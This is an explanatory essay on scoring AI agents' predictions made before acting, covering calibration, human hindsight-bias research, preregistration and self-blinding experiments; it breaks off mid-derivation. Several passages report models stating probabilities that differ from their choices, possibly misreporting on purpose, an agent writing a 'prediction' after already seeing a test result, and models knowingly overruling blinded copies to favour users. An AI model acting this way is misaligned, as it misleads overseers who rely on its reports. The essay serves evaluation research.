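# Asking AI agents to predict outcomes before they act, and scoring the predictions

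## What a prediction made before acting can test

A prior prediction is a statement of what an action will lead to, written before its author can know the result. Researchers ask AI agents for such predictions because comparing them with the actual results tests how well an agent anticipates its surroundings, which counting finished tasks measures only indirectly. Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands to repair software, has just written a patch. Before running anything, it predicts that eleven of the twelve tests in the relevant file will pass and that one, on empty input, will fail. When it runs the tests, ten pass. The empty-input test fails as predicted, but so does a test on file names with accents, which the agent expected to pass. The test results alone would not distinguish the two failures. Comparing them with the predictions shows that the agent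 already knew its patch didn't handle empty input but was wrong about what the code does with accented file names.

Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, ran a similar test on real software. They took 435 examples from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of GitHub bug reports with patches that fix them, and showed twelve models a test and the code it executes, from before or after the fix. Each model had to predict whether the test would pass, and the researchers compared its answer with a recorded run. GPT-5.5 did best. It predicted 73.5% of the failures that occurred, and 98.7% of the failures it predicted were real. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted 34.5% of the failures that occurred. Most of the models were strongly biased towards predicting a pass, which gives correct answers as long as the code works. The models had not written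 the patches themselves, and the researchers had selected the executed code for them, help that a working agent would not get.

### The agent and its world model

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. Each call is an action. What comes back (test output, an error message, the contents of a file) is an observation. The history $h_t$ is everything up to step $t$: the task, the earlier actions and the earlier observations. A world model is whatever the agent has, explicit or implicit, that lets it predict what follows from an action in a given situation. In symbols, it is an estimate of

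$$P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

the probability of the next observation $o_{t+1}$ given the history and the chosen action $a_t$. In the opening case $a_t$ is the command that runs the test file, and the agent's list is a summary of its estimate with the probabilities left out.

An agent's observations never show it the whole state of its environment, which includes details such as the library versions on the machine. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, uses separate notation for state and observation. It also distinguishes a predictor, which is good for one step, from a simulator, which can chain many steps and still give usable results. An agent needs only a predictor to forecast the next test run, but it needs something closer to a simulator to forecast how an afternoon of work will end.

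The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes video generators, learned simulators and predictive dynamics models under the term, and requires only that a model capture the properties that matter for its purpose. In coding agents, the world model is mostly what Bogomolov and Zharov call implicit, meaning that language models pick it up from general training on code. An implicit model isn't stored in a separate file that researchers can inspect, but they can examine it by asking for predictions or by probing the network's internal activations.

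### What to ask for

The narrowest prediction to ask for is the agent's next observation, such as what a command will print. The result arrives within seconds and a single run yields dozens of them, so this is a quick test of local knowledge, such as whether a function exists or which error a missing file causes. But many of these predictions are easy, and a high score may show little more than that the commands had predictable output.

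A measured result is a quantity or event defined by a measurement, and it is often further in the future. Predicting one tests whether the agent can work out consequences that no single line of code states. Bogomolov and Zharov also asked their models to predict running time and peak memory. The answers were mostly too high, often by a factor of ten or more, and bunched towards the average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which supervised the jobs while the experiments ran, kept predicting about 20 minutes for runs that took from 7 minutes to 2 hours. *MLE-World* (2026) similarly tests predictions of whether a machine-learning run will finish cleanly, time out or crash, and with which error.

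Some measured results are outside the agent's view. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, train a model to predict the "blast set" of a code change, meaning the services, libraries and datastores elsewhere that the change will break. An agent working in one repository could correctly predict everything it observes and still fail to predict any of that damage.

The agent can also predict its own success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, call this P(IS), "probability that I succeed". It is the chance that an agent built on a particular model completes a particular task, given the information available when someone asks. This forecast depends on both how the environment behaves and what the agent does over the coming steps, so it tests the agent's model of its own abilities as well as its world model. A wrong forecast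 does not by itself show which of the two was wrong.

Success also tends to depend on a standard that the agent cannot see, so a coding agent can correctly predict that its own tests will pass and still be wrong that its patch is correct. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines 893 runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B at the moment one of the agent's own tests first passed. In about half of them, the agent had run the file or module that contained the hidden tests used for grading, yet 28% of the patches in those runs failed the grading.

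### Calibration and discrimination

When an agent's predictions include probabilities, a single miss is weak evidence about their quality, so they need to be assessed over many cases. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the predictions are perfectly calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the predictions separate cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't.

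A forecaster can be good at calibration or discrimination without being good at both. Suppose 30 of 100 patches are correct. A forecaster who gives every patch a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, since correct and faulty patches get the same number. This forecaster knows only the base rate, the share of cases in which the event occurs. A second forecaster gives each correct patch 95% and each faulty one 85%. Discrimination is perfect because every correct patch ranks above every faulty one, but calibration is very poor because the patches rated at 85% never work.

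Kaddour and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's predictions were poorly calibrated and barely distinguished its successes from its failures. The agent succeeded on 22% of 100 software tasks, but before starting, it estimated its chance of success at 99% on average. In a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher estimate about 53% of the time (counting ties as half), while chance would give 50%.

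Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. A record of past forecasts can be used to rescale new ones, so that a stated 90% becomes, say, 35%. When Kaddour and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for finished patches, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so it adds no information about which patches are good. Discrimination is therefore more useful for judging a world model, though calibration matters most to anyone who has to act on the number.

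### Why task success is a poor substitute

An agent can finish a task without anticipating the results of its actions, so counting finished tasks, though simpler, can't replace scoring predictions. Suppose each edit an agent makes has an independent 30% chance of passing the tests, and the agent may run the tests after every edit. It then has an 83% chance of succeeding within five tries ($1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$), even if it has no idea which edit will work, because it can keep editing until the tests pass. If it had predicted "pass" before each edit and succeeded on the fifth, four of its five predictions would have been wrong.

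Luck can also change an agent's score on the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but does not remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified and found that the success rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. The paper recommends reporting both an optimistic bound, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds, and a pessimistic bound, the chance that all $k$ succeed. For the agent whose edits succeed 30% of the time, these bounds are 83% and 0.2% when $k = 5$.

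Predictions make it easier to account for luck if they are given as probabilities. When an agent gives a risky step a 60% chance of success and then fails, that failure alone doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, but failing on most of the steps it rates at 60% would show that it is overconfident.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

A correct prediction can come from a wrong model. The standard example is Kepler's ellipses, which gave the positions of the planets with great precision but did not explain why the planets move that way, and were no use for other problems that required Newton's laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reproduced this situation with a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. They trained it on simulated orbits until it could predict trajectories well, even in solar systems that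 were not in its training data. They then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to output the gravitational force on a planet, and the forces it gave were badly wrong. The formula that best fitted those forces looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed depending on which slice of the data was used.

More data is not necessarily the remedy. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, what the network learned depended on how much of the past trajectory it could see. With a long stretch it fitted ellipses, and it learned something Newtonian only when the researchers cut the stretch to two steps. Both kinds of model can forecast familiar cases well, so telling them apart requires a forecast for a case on which they disagree.

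Coding agents have a similar problem because they lean towards predicting "passes". Bogomolov and Zharov attribute this to models relying more on the natural-language meaning of code (roughly, what its names and comments suggest) than on its structure. Such a model will be right about most well-named functions but wrong about a function whose name no longer matches what it does.

The prediction may also have little to do with the action. An agent could write "80%" because that number is common in such sentences, while its choice of the next command depends on something else. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this. If the stated probability reflects all the information about the outcome that the agent uses, then the agent's choice should add no information about the outcome beyond that probability. In the paper's medical tasks, the choices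 did add some, though little for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) likewise found that stated probabilities are good but imperfect guides to what capable models choose. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test would not prove sincerity, since a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport on purpose and still pass.

### A model recovered from behaviour

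Predictions can test an agent's world model only if the agent has one. In *General agents contain world models* (ICML 2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that agents above a certain level of generality must have a world model. Such agents are therefore exceptions to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from acting and perceiving without any internal representation.

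Their theorem needs several assumptions. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, some course of action can lead from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the state in full and is deterministic: a fixed rule that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as "reach this state, then land in that one at the next step", or an either-or choice between such sequences; $n$ is its depth. Finally, the agent must be competent. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance that any agent could have. If all this holds and $n$ is greater than 1, the agent's choices alone determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with

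$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition that happens half the time, an optimal agent ($\delta = 0$) with goals of depth 101 estimates the probability to within 0.07. With $\delta = 0.5$, the margin widens only to 0.10. But for a transition with a 1% chance, even the optimal agent's margin is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself. A highly competent agent may therefore lack a usable estimate of a rare transition's probability.

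In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose an action leads to some outcome with probability 0.3, and the agent is given a goal that involves trying the action a hundred times. It can achieve the goal if the outcome occurs at most $r$ times or if it occurs more than $r$ times, and its first move commits it to one of these. A competent agent chooses "more than $r$" when $r$ is small and switches to "at most $r$" as $r$ rises. The switch comes near $r = 30$, so the switching point gives an estimate of the probability. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the very next state. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing definite can be inferred about the probabilities from that agent's choices, because it only has to know which action is best.

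The theorem's assumptions are strict, but the result does not seem to depend on all of them. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even from agents that broke the competence condition by failing completely on some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and, if $\delta$ is below one half, to agents that randomise. However, a software project with live services and changing dependencies is far from a finite, unchanging environment, and current coding agents hardly meet a competence bound over every goal of a given depth. The theorem makes it plausible that a capable agent has a world model worth testing, but does not guarantee this for any particular agent.

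The proof also doesn't guarantee that the agent can put its model into words. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it, and the model they recover approximates the true environment rather than the agent's own view of it. An observer extracts this model by giving the agent a long series of artificial goals and watching its first move, so the agent never has to describe anything. A language model could choose exactly as if a test failed three times in ten, but write "5%" when asked for the chance of failure. Its written forecasts would then score poorly even though the model encoded in its behaviour was accurate. It could also write the correct number but choose as if the chance were different.

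## What research on people says about committing to a forecast

A written forecast may be an imperfect guide to what its author expects, but it is often better than an account given after the result. Since the 1970s psychologists have studied hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more predictable than it was. A manager who gave a product launch a 60% chance of success in March may be certain in June, after it has succeeded, that the chance was always at least 80%. Nobody can correct her if she didn't write down her original forecast.

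### Judging an event with and without its ending

The classic experiments come from a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, which a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a final sentence that gave the ending, which was different for each group and true for only one. All five groups then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the passage. In one version, with 20 students per group, the average estimates were as follows.

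| Ending | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions, with other students and other events (a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases), which gave 24 such comparisons. The estimate rose in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average, whether or not the ending was true. The students also weighed the evidence differently depending on the ending they had read. On a seven-point scale of relevance, those who had read of a British victory rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78 on average, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11.

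Raising the estimate can be reasonable, because someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has a reason to expect more of them in the next war. The mistake is to believe that one would have given the higher number without the news. Fischhoff tested this in a second experiment, in which 80 students read an ending but were told to answer as if they hadn't. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known it. In a third experiment, students tried to guess the answers of uninformed students elsewhere, and knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

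Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also studied how people remember forecasts they had actually made. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, they tried to recall their estimates and said which events they thought had happened. The estimates they recalled were higher than their original ones for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

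These errors made the forecasts seem more accurate than they had been. Too many of the events that participants had originally rated as very unlikely or impossible happened, but almost none of the events they remembered rating that way did. Participants who relied on memory would have concluded that little had surprised them, and so would have seen no reason to forecast differently next time.

Fischhoff and Beyth needed the original written forecasts to find this. Fischhoff's 1975 experiments didn't, because he assigned students to groups at random, so the uninformed group's answers were a fair estimate of what the others would have thought without being told the outcome. But comparing groups gives only an average. Showing that a particular person has misremembered a particular forecast requires comparing their recollection with the original. An agent that has just finished a task usually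 has one run and no uninformed group to compare it with, so checking its recollection also requires the original forecast.

### Research results that look obvious afterwards

Paul Slovic and Fischhoff applied the idea to science in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977). Their participants read descriptions of experiments with two possible outcomes. Some learned that the first trial had given a certain result, while others only imagined that it would. The first group was more confident that further trials would repeat the result. Someone who sees a finding only after publication may therefore think it more obvious and more likely to hold up than they would have beforehand.

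Recent replications of these effects have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment with 608 people and found an effect of $d = 0.40$ (the gap between two group averages, in standard deviations), according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. They also repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found $d = 0.60$, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. But Seda and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered replication of that second experiment with 431 Brazilians, reported in *Hindsight Bias*, and found no difference between judgments made with and without knowing the outcome. An exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave only $d = 0.12$. The reported confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, isn't centred on that value, so one of the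 figures may be wrong. The atlas lists a second failed replication, by Pinto (2024), but its title and wording are so similar to those of *Hindsight Bias* that it may report the same data.

The wider literature supports a real but modest hindsight bias. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, cite a 2004 meta-analysis of 252 effects from 95 studies, which found an average of $d = 0.39$. They call the bias large. An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's *The hindsight bias* (1991), called it small, but its correlation of 0.17 converts to a $d$ of about 0.35, so the two estimates are similar. With $d = 0.39$ and normally distributed answers, a random person who knows the result will give it a higher probability than a random person who doesn't about 61% of the time, so the bias would be easy to miss in a single case.

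Hindsight bias also has three parts that can change independently. People may misremember their forecast, feel that the outcome was inevitable, or feel that they could have foreseen it. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* measured all three in the same participants. Their recalled expectations shifted towards the outcome by about 7 points, yet they rated the outcome as less inevitable and less foreseeable than they had before it happened. A person can therefore sincerely report being surprised and still misremember the forecast, so asking forecasters whether they were surprised doesn't replace a record of the forecast.

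### Why it happens and what reduces it

Fischhoff preferred the explanation that people fit a result into what they already know as soon as they hear it. Facts that point towards the result come to seem more important and other facts less so. This takes no effort, so people don't notice that their view has changed and can't return to their earlier one. He also suggested that people might start from certainty, because the event did happen, and lower their estimate too little. Later accounts add that a result feels easy to have predicted when it is easy to explain, and that some people find a predictable world more comfortable. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found an asymmetry in their data that suggested cognitive causes more than motives such as the wish for a predictable world.

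If the change goes unnoticed, telling people to correct for it should do little, and that is what experiments find. Fischhoff's instruction to answer as if ignorant reduced the shift from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference small enough to be chance. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, cite research in which the difficulty of simulating ignorance persisted even when experimenters paid people to succeed. (A language model, unlike a person, can pass the question to a copy of itself that never saw the answer.)

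Making people work out how things could have gone otherwise has had more success. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history and the supposedly correct diagnosis, and asked what probability they would have given it. Fewer of them showed the bias if they first had to write down one reason for each possible diagnosis. But in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently showed more bias, apparently because the difficulty of finding ten made the actual outcome seem inevitable.

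Wu and colleagues tested a remedy for a visual version of the problem. Their participants saw clear photographs and estimated how many other people had spotted a human figure in blurred copies. They overestimated the number, but by less when the researchers showed them where those people had looked.

These methods reduce the bias but don't remove it, and they all ask people who know the answer to think as if they didn't. A written forecast makes this unnecessary because the original number is there to read, however people now feel about the result. But it preserves only what the forecaster wrote down. If the manager recorded "60% that the launch succeeds" without her reasons, she can still misremember which risks she had in mind.

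### Judging a decision by its result

A written forecast gives less protection against outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this bias in 1988 with medical cases. In one, a surgeon operates on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants rated the surgeon's decision more highly when the patient lived than when he died, although the stated odds were the same. That experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication with 692, in which good results again raised the ratings. Each person in the replication saw only one of the two endings, so nobody could compare them and try to be consistent.

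Hindsight bias distorts people's estimates of how likely the result was. Outcome bias can appear even when the likelihood is printed on the page, as the 8% was. Suppose an agent gives a risky database migration a 90% chance of working, runs it with its user's approval and loses an hour of data. Because the forecast was recorded, nobody can later claim that the agent was certain. But whether the migration was a good idea depends on what was at stake and what else the agent could have done, and a reviewer who has just restored the data may not judge that fairly. Having someone review the decision before the result arrives, or without being told the result, could reduce this risk.

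### Preregistration

Scientists do the same when they preregister a study. Before collecting data, they publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis. Clinical trials adopted preregistration first, and psychology followed in the 2010s after many of its published findings failed to replicate. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, say its purpose is to let reviewers distinguish prediction from postdiction. A postdiction is an explanation that a researcher forms after seeing the data and may mistake for a prediction. Postdictions are a normal way to find new hypotheses, but data that suggested a hypothesis can't also test it, because the hypothesis was bound to fit them.

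Preregistration also limits how many analyses a researcher can try before reporting one. If there is no real effect and each of twenty independent analyses has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% ($1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$). *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz, 2026) cites a simulation by Simmons and colleagues in which flexibility in just five ordinary decisions, such as when to stop collecting data, raised the false-positive rate from 5% to over 60%.

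Several comparisons suggest that preregistration changes what researchers report. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) examined parapsychology, a field in which most scientists expect no true effects. They found significant results in 16% of preregistered studies, compared with 46.6% of studies published without preregistration in the same period. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found positive results in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers. But a registered report does more than commit researchers to a plan. The journal also reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the experiment, so null results that might otherwise have gone unpublished are published.

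The effect is harder to find when preregistration comes without that guarantee. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples (an average of 960 against 537), but they were no less likely to report significant results, and their effects were not reliably smaller. Because the studies were matched, this is stronger evidence about commitment than the raw differences in parapsychology and registered reports, although researchers still chose which studies to preregister.

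Many of the commitments were loose, which may partly explain the null result. Van den Akker and colleagues also compared 300 preregistrations with the papers that followed, and found inconsistencies in basics such as how the researchers measured their variables and which statistical model they used. Maziarz reports that about half of preregistered psychology experiments left out at least one of their planned hypotheses. He also cites Brodeur and colleagues (2024), who studied field experiments in economics and concluded that a sufficiently detailed analysis plan does reduce the room for adjusting results afterwards. If they are right, an agent's forecast has to be specific enough to rule something out, and a forecast like "the fix should mostly work" is too vague to rule out much.

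Preregistration also doesn't seem to change how researchers see their own findings. In *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, Blank, Bernstein and colleagues tested the common claim that it protects researchers from thinking they knew the answer all along, and found no relation. According to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, the correlation in that study between having preregistered and finding the results expected was −0.01 among 351 people presenting posters at conferences. The study relied on the presenters' own reports, with no earlier estimates to check them against, so it may have missed some bias. Still, the result fits the view that a record works because it can be checked, regardless of how its author feels.

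Szollosi and Donkin make a more basic objection in *Is preregistration worthwhile?*: how much a test can show depends on how well the statistical model represents the theory, and a timestamp doesn't improve that. This is correct, since a prediction that doesn't follow from a theory doesn't test it, however early it was written. But a well-designed test can also lose its value if the researcher adjusts it after seeing the results, and a timestamp helps guard against that.

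### When experiments are cheap

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that the low cost of experiments on language models makes preregistering them more necessary, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report the one that worked. An expensive experiment limits how many versions a researcher can try. Vaccaro is replying to the economist John Horton and colleagues, who have doubted that preregistering these experiments is worth the trouble. The experiments can cost a dollar and take half a minute, so anyone who doubts a result can run the experiment again.

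To show how much room researchers have to make different choices, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, where an estimate drifts towards a number mentioned beforehand. She varied the model, the system prompt, the question, the treatment of outliers and a few other reasonable choices, which produced 2,430 versions of the same experiment. Some showed a strong human-like effect, some showed none and some showed the reverse. Anyone who reran just one version would have reproduced its result but learned nothing about the other 2,429. Horton and colleagues' objection therefore holds only if sceptics rerun the alternatives as well as the published version, and Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will.

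Cheap experiments also make preregistration easier to fake. A researcher can explore freely, find a version that works, register it as if it were new and then run it again. In Vaccaro's template, researchers give a history of their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried, and state that data collection has not begun. She accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie on the form, but argues that an auditable record makes lying riskier. Maziarz describes a way to game preregistration without lying. If journals reward novelty and results are sensitive to small changes in design, each team can openly preregister a design chosen to contradict the previous study, and the literature fills with well-documented studies whose results conflict.

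A software agent could use the same trick by running a test and then writing down its "prediction". The agent's claim that it hasn't looked at the result is weak protection. A log outside the agent's control that stores the prediction before the test command runs is stronger, though it must also cover earlier runs of the same test.

### Whether commitment makes forecasts better

Keeping a record of forecasts lets people judge them, and it might also improve them. Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who became good at forecasting. American forecasters began giving the public probabilities of rain in the 1960s, and Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found them very well calibrated. But these forecasters also forecast the same kind of event every day, learned the answer within hours and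 started from good statistical guidance, so recording forecasts may not by itself explain their calibration.

Political experts who recorded forecasts under less favourable conditions did much worse than the weather forecasters. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of probability estimates from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, the experts were overconfident and less accurate than simple statistical extrapolations. They had committed to their forecasts as firmly as the weather forecasters had, so writing a forecast down is not enough to make it accurate. Politics is also harder to predict than tomorrow's rain, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to feedback.

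Better evidence comes from the geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded from 2011 to 2015, because they included randomised experiments. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to put probabilities on questions such as whether a government would fall by a given date. Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Training in probability and working in teams each improved calibration and discrimination. So did putting the top 2% of forecasters together in elite teams, though the researchers had selected these people because they were already good at forecasting.

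*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of forecasting training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over four years, compared with a control group. The training taught people, among other things, to begin with the base rate of similar events and to average several estimates. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between a stated probability and what happened. Volunteers who forecast more also tended to be more accurate, but they chose how much to forecast, and the keener ones may have been better anyway.

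The control group also recorded forecasts and received scores, so the gains of 6 to 11% reflect what training added, not what recording or scoring contributed. The tournaments could hardly have measured those contributions, because an unrecorded forecast can't be scored.

Studies in which researchers forecast experimental results come closer to isolating the act of committing to a forecast. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid thousands of online workers to press two keys in alternation and varied the incentive, from different rates of pay to appeals to charity or competition. They gave 208 academic experts the results for three benchmark conditions and asked them to forecast the other 15. The experts answered once, with no training, no team and no scores along the way. Their average forecast was quite accurate and beat 96% of the individual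 forecasts, because individual errors partly cancelled out. Experts with higher academic rank, more citations or more experience with similar experiments were not more accurate.

DellaVigna and Pope's experts were accurate as a group because of what they already knew and because someone averaged their answers, and averaging requires recorded forecasts. The study shows how much information one round of written predictions can contain, but it had no comparison group of experts who thought about the results without committing to a forecast. An experiment to isolate the effect of recording would need two groups that spent the same months on the same kind of question, with only one group writing down its forecasts and neither receiving scores. Both groups would then forecast a new set of questions. Neither the tournaments nor this study made that comparison.

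## How knowing the result changes a language model's judgement

A language model may know how an event ended because the result is in its context, the text it receives for the current task, such as a test log or a user's message. It may also know because the event took place before its training ended and the result was in its training data. Researchers can delete a result from the context and put the same question to a fresh copy of the model, which gives them the uninformed judgement that people can't recover once they know the ending. This doesn't work for a result in the training data, because every copy of the model went through the same training.

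### When the result is in the context

Tests for hindsight bias in models have a similar design to Fischhoff's experiments with students. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), models answer a control version and a treatment version of a question, and a shift towards the true value in the treatment version counts as hindsight bias. A model, unlike a person, can answer both versions in separate sessions. As Christian and Mazor point out, this lets researchers measure a bias in a single case. If an agent's database migration fails, a reviewer can cut the transcript just before the failure, give it to a copy of the agent and ask how likely the migration is to work. A model's answers vary randomly, so the reviewer should ask several times.

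Courts face this problem whenever they judge negligence, because they must decide whether someone could have foreseen an accident that has already happened. Almeida and colleagues (2024) used language models to repeat a study of hindsight in judgements of legal responsibility. Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (2026) reports that the effects were much larger than in people. Those models are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

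Matsuura and colleagues (2026) showed models complete clinical timelines, including what happened to the patient later. The models' judgements shifted in a way consistent with hindsight, according to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026). A model can fairly use a blood test from the third day to work out what was wrong with the patient on the first, but it shows hindsight bias if it uses that test to judge what a doctor could have known on the first day.

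### Asking a copy that doesn't know

Christian and Mazor's remedy, which they call self-blinding, is to have a fresh copy of the model judge the case without the information that might bias it. They tested it on race and gender, not on known results, but in both situations the model has information that its answer shouldn't depend on. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and made eight versions of each by varying the person's race and gender, plus a ninth that mentioned neither. They then measured how far the log-odds of a "yes" in the eight versions differed from the log-odds in the ninth.

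The average difference was 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. A difference of 1.34 moves a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%. Simple instructions increased the difference, and so did showing the model a version without race and gender later in the same conversation.

| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
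| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only the redacted version above | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions mostly reduced the models' average preference for particular groups, and the last one removed any measurable preference. But the models reached this fairer average by giving answers they would not have given if they had really been ignorant. This second failure matters more for hindsight, because the aim is to recover what the model would have said without knowing the result.

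Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves and reading its answer. When the researchers wrote the redacted question and supplied the copy's reply, both models mostly adopted it. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they had no instruction, and they no longer showed a significant preference for any group. The models were less reliable when they had to use the tool on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted a copy in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%, and about a third of GPT-4.1's questions revealed the person's gender through a pronoun.

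The models also overruled their copies selectively. In a second test, they judged disputes between the user and another person, and the copy didn't know which of the two was the user. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly partial. An agent that has seen a result could overrule a copy's forecast in the same way, so storing the copy's answer directly is safer than letting the agent report it.

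No one has yet shown that self-blinding works as well for known results as it does for pronouns. Results may be harder to remove, because an apology, a rollback command or a late timestamp can each reveal that something failed. Cutting off the transcript at the point when the agent acts removes most of these traces, if the whole transcript was saved.

### Writing claims down before a complaint

An agent can also record its judgement before anyone responds to its work. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested this with five of Google's Gemini models. The method is named after a book by Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, who recommends writing down what you believe, why, and how sure you are before you see how a decision turns out. In Bui's experiments, the agent usually then receives a complaint from a simulated user.

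In one session, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote login code that handles cookies, and the code passed all 153 hidden tests. The user then said the cookie handling didn't seem right and told the agent to redo it, without naming a case that failed. An ordinary agent apologised and rewrote the code, and three of the tests then failed. An agent using Bui's method had already recorded a 95% probability that the cookie handling worked and named a test that supported this. It kept the code and asked the user which case was wrong.

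The record usually lists three to ten claims about the current work, each with a probability and the supporting evidence, or a note that the claim is a guess. It also lists options that the agent has rejected. When the user replies, the agent works out which claims the reply concerns and leaves the others alone. What it does next depends on the claim's probability and on how specific the reply is:

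| Recorded probability | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Keep the work and ask what failed | Check the reported fault, and change the work only if the check finds an error |
| Below 50% | Ask one question before editing | Fix that part and keep the rest |

Bui motivates the separation with Bayes' rule. Let $z$ be 1 if a requirement is met and 0 if it isn't, let $e$ be the evidence from earlier checks and let $u$ be the user's message. Then

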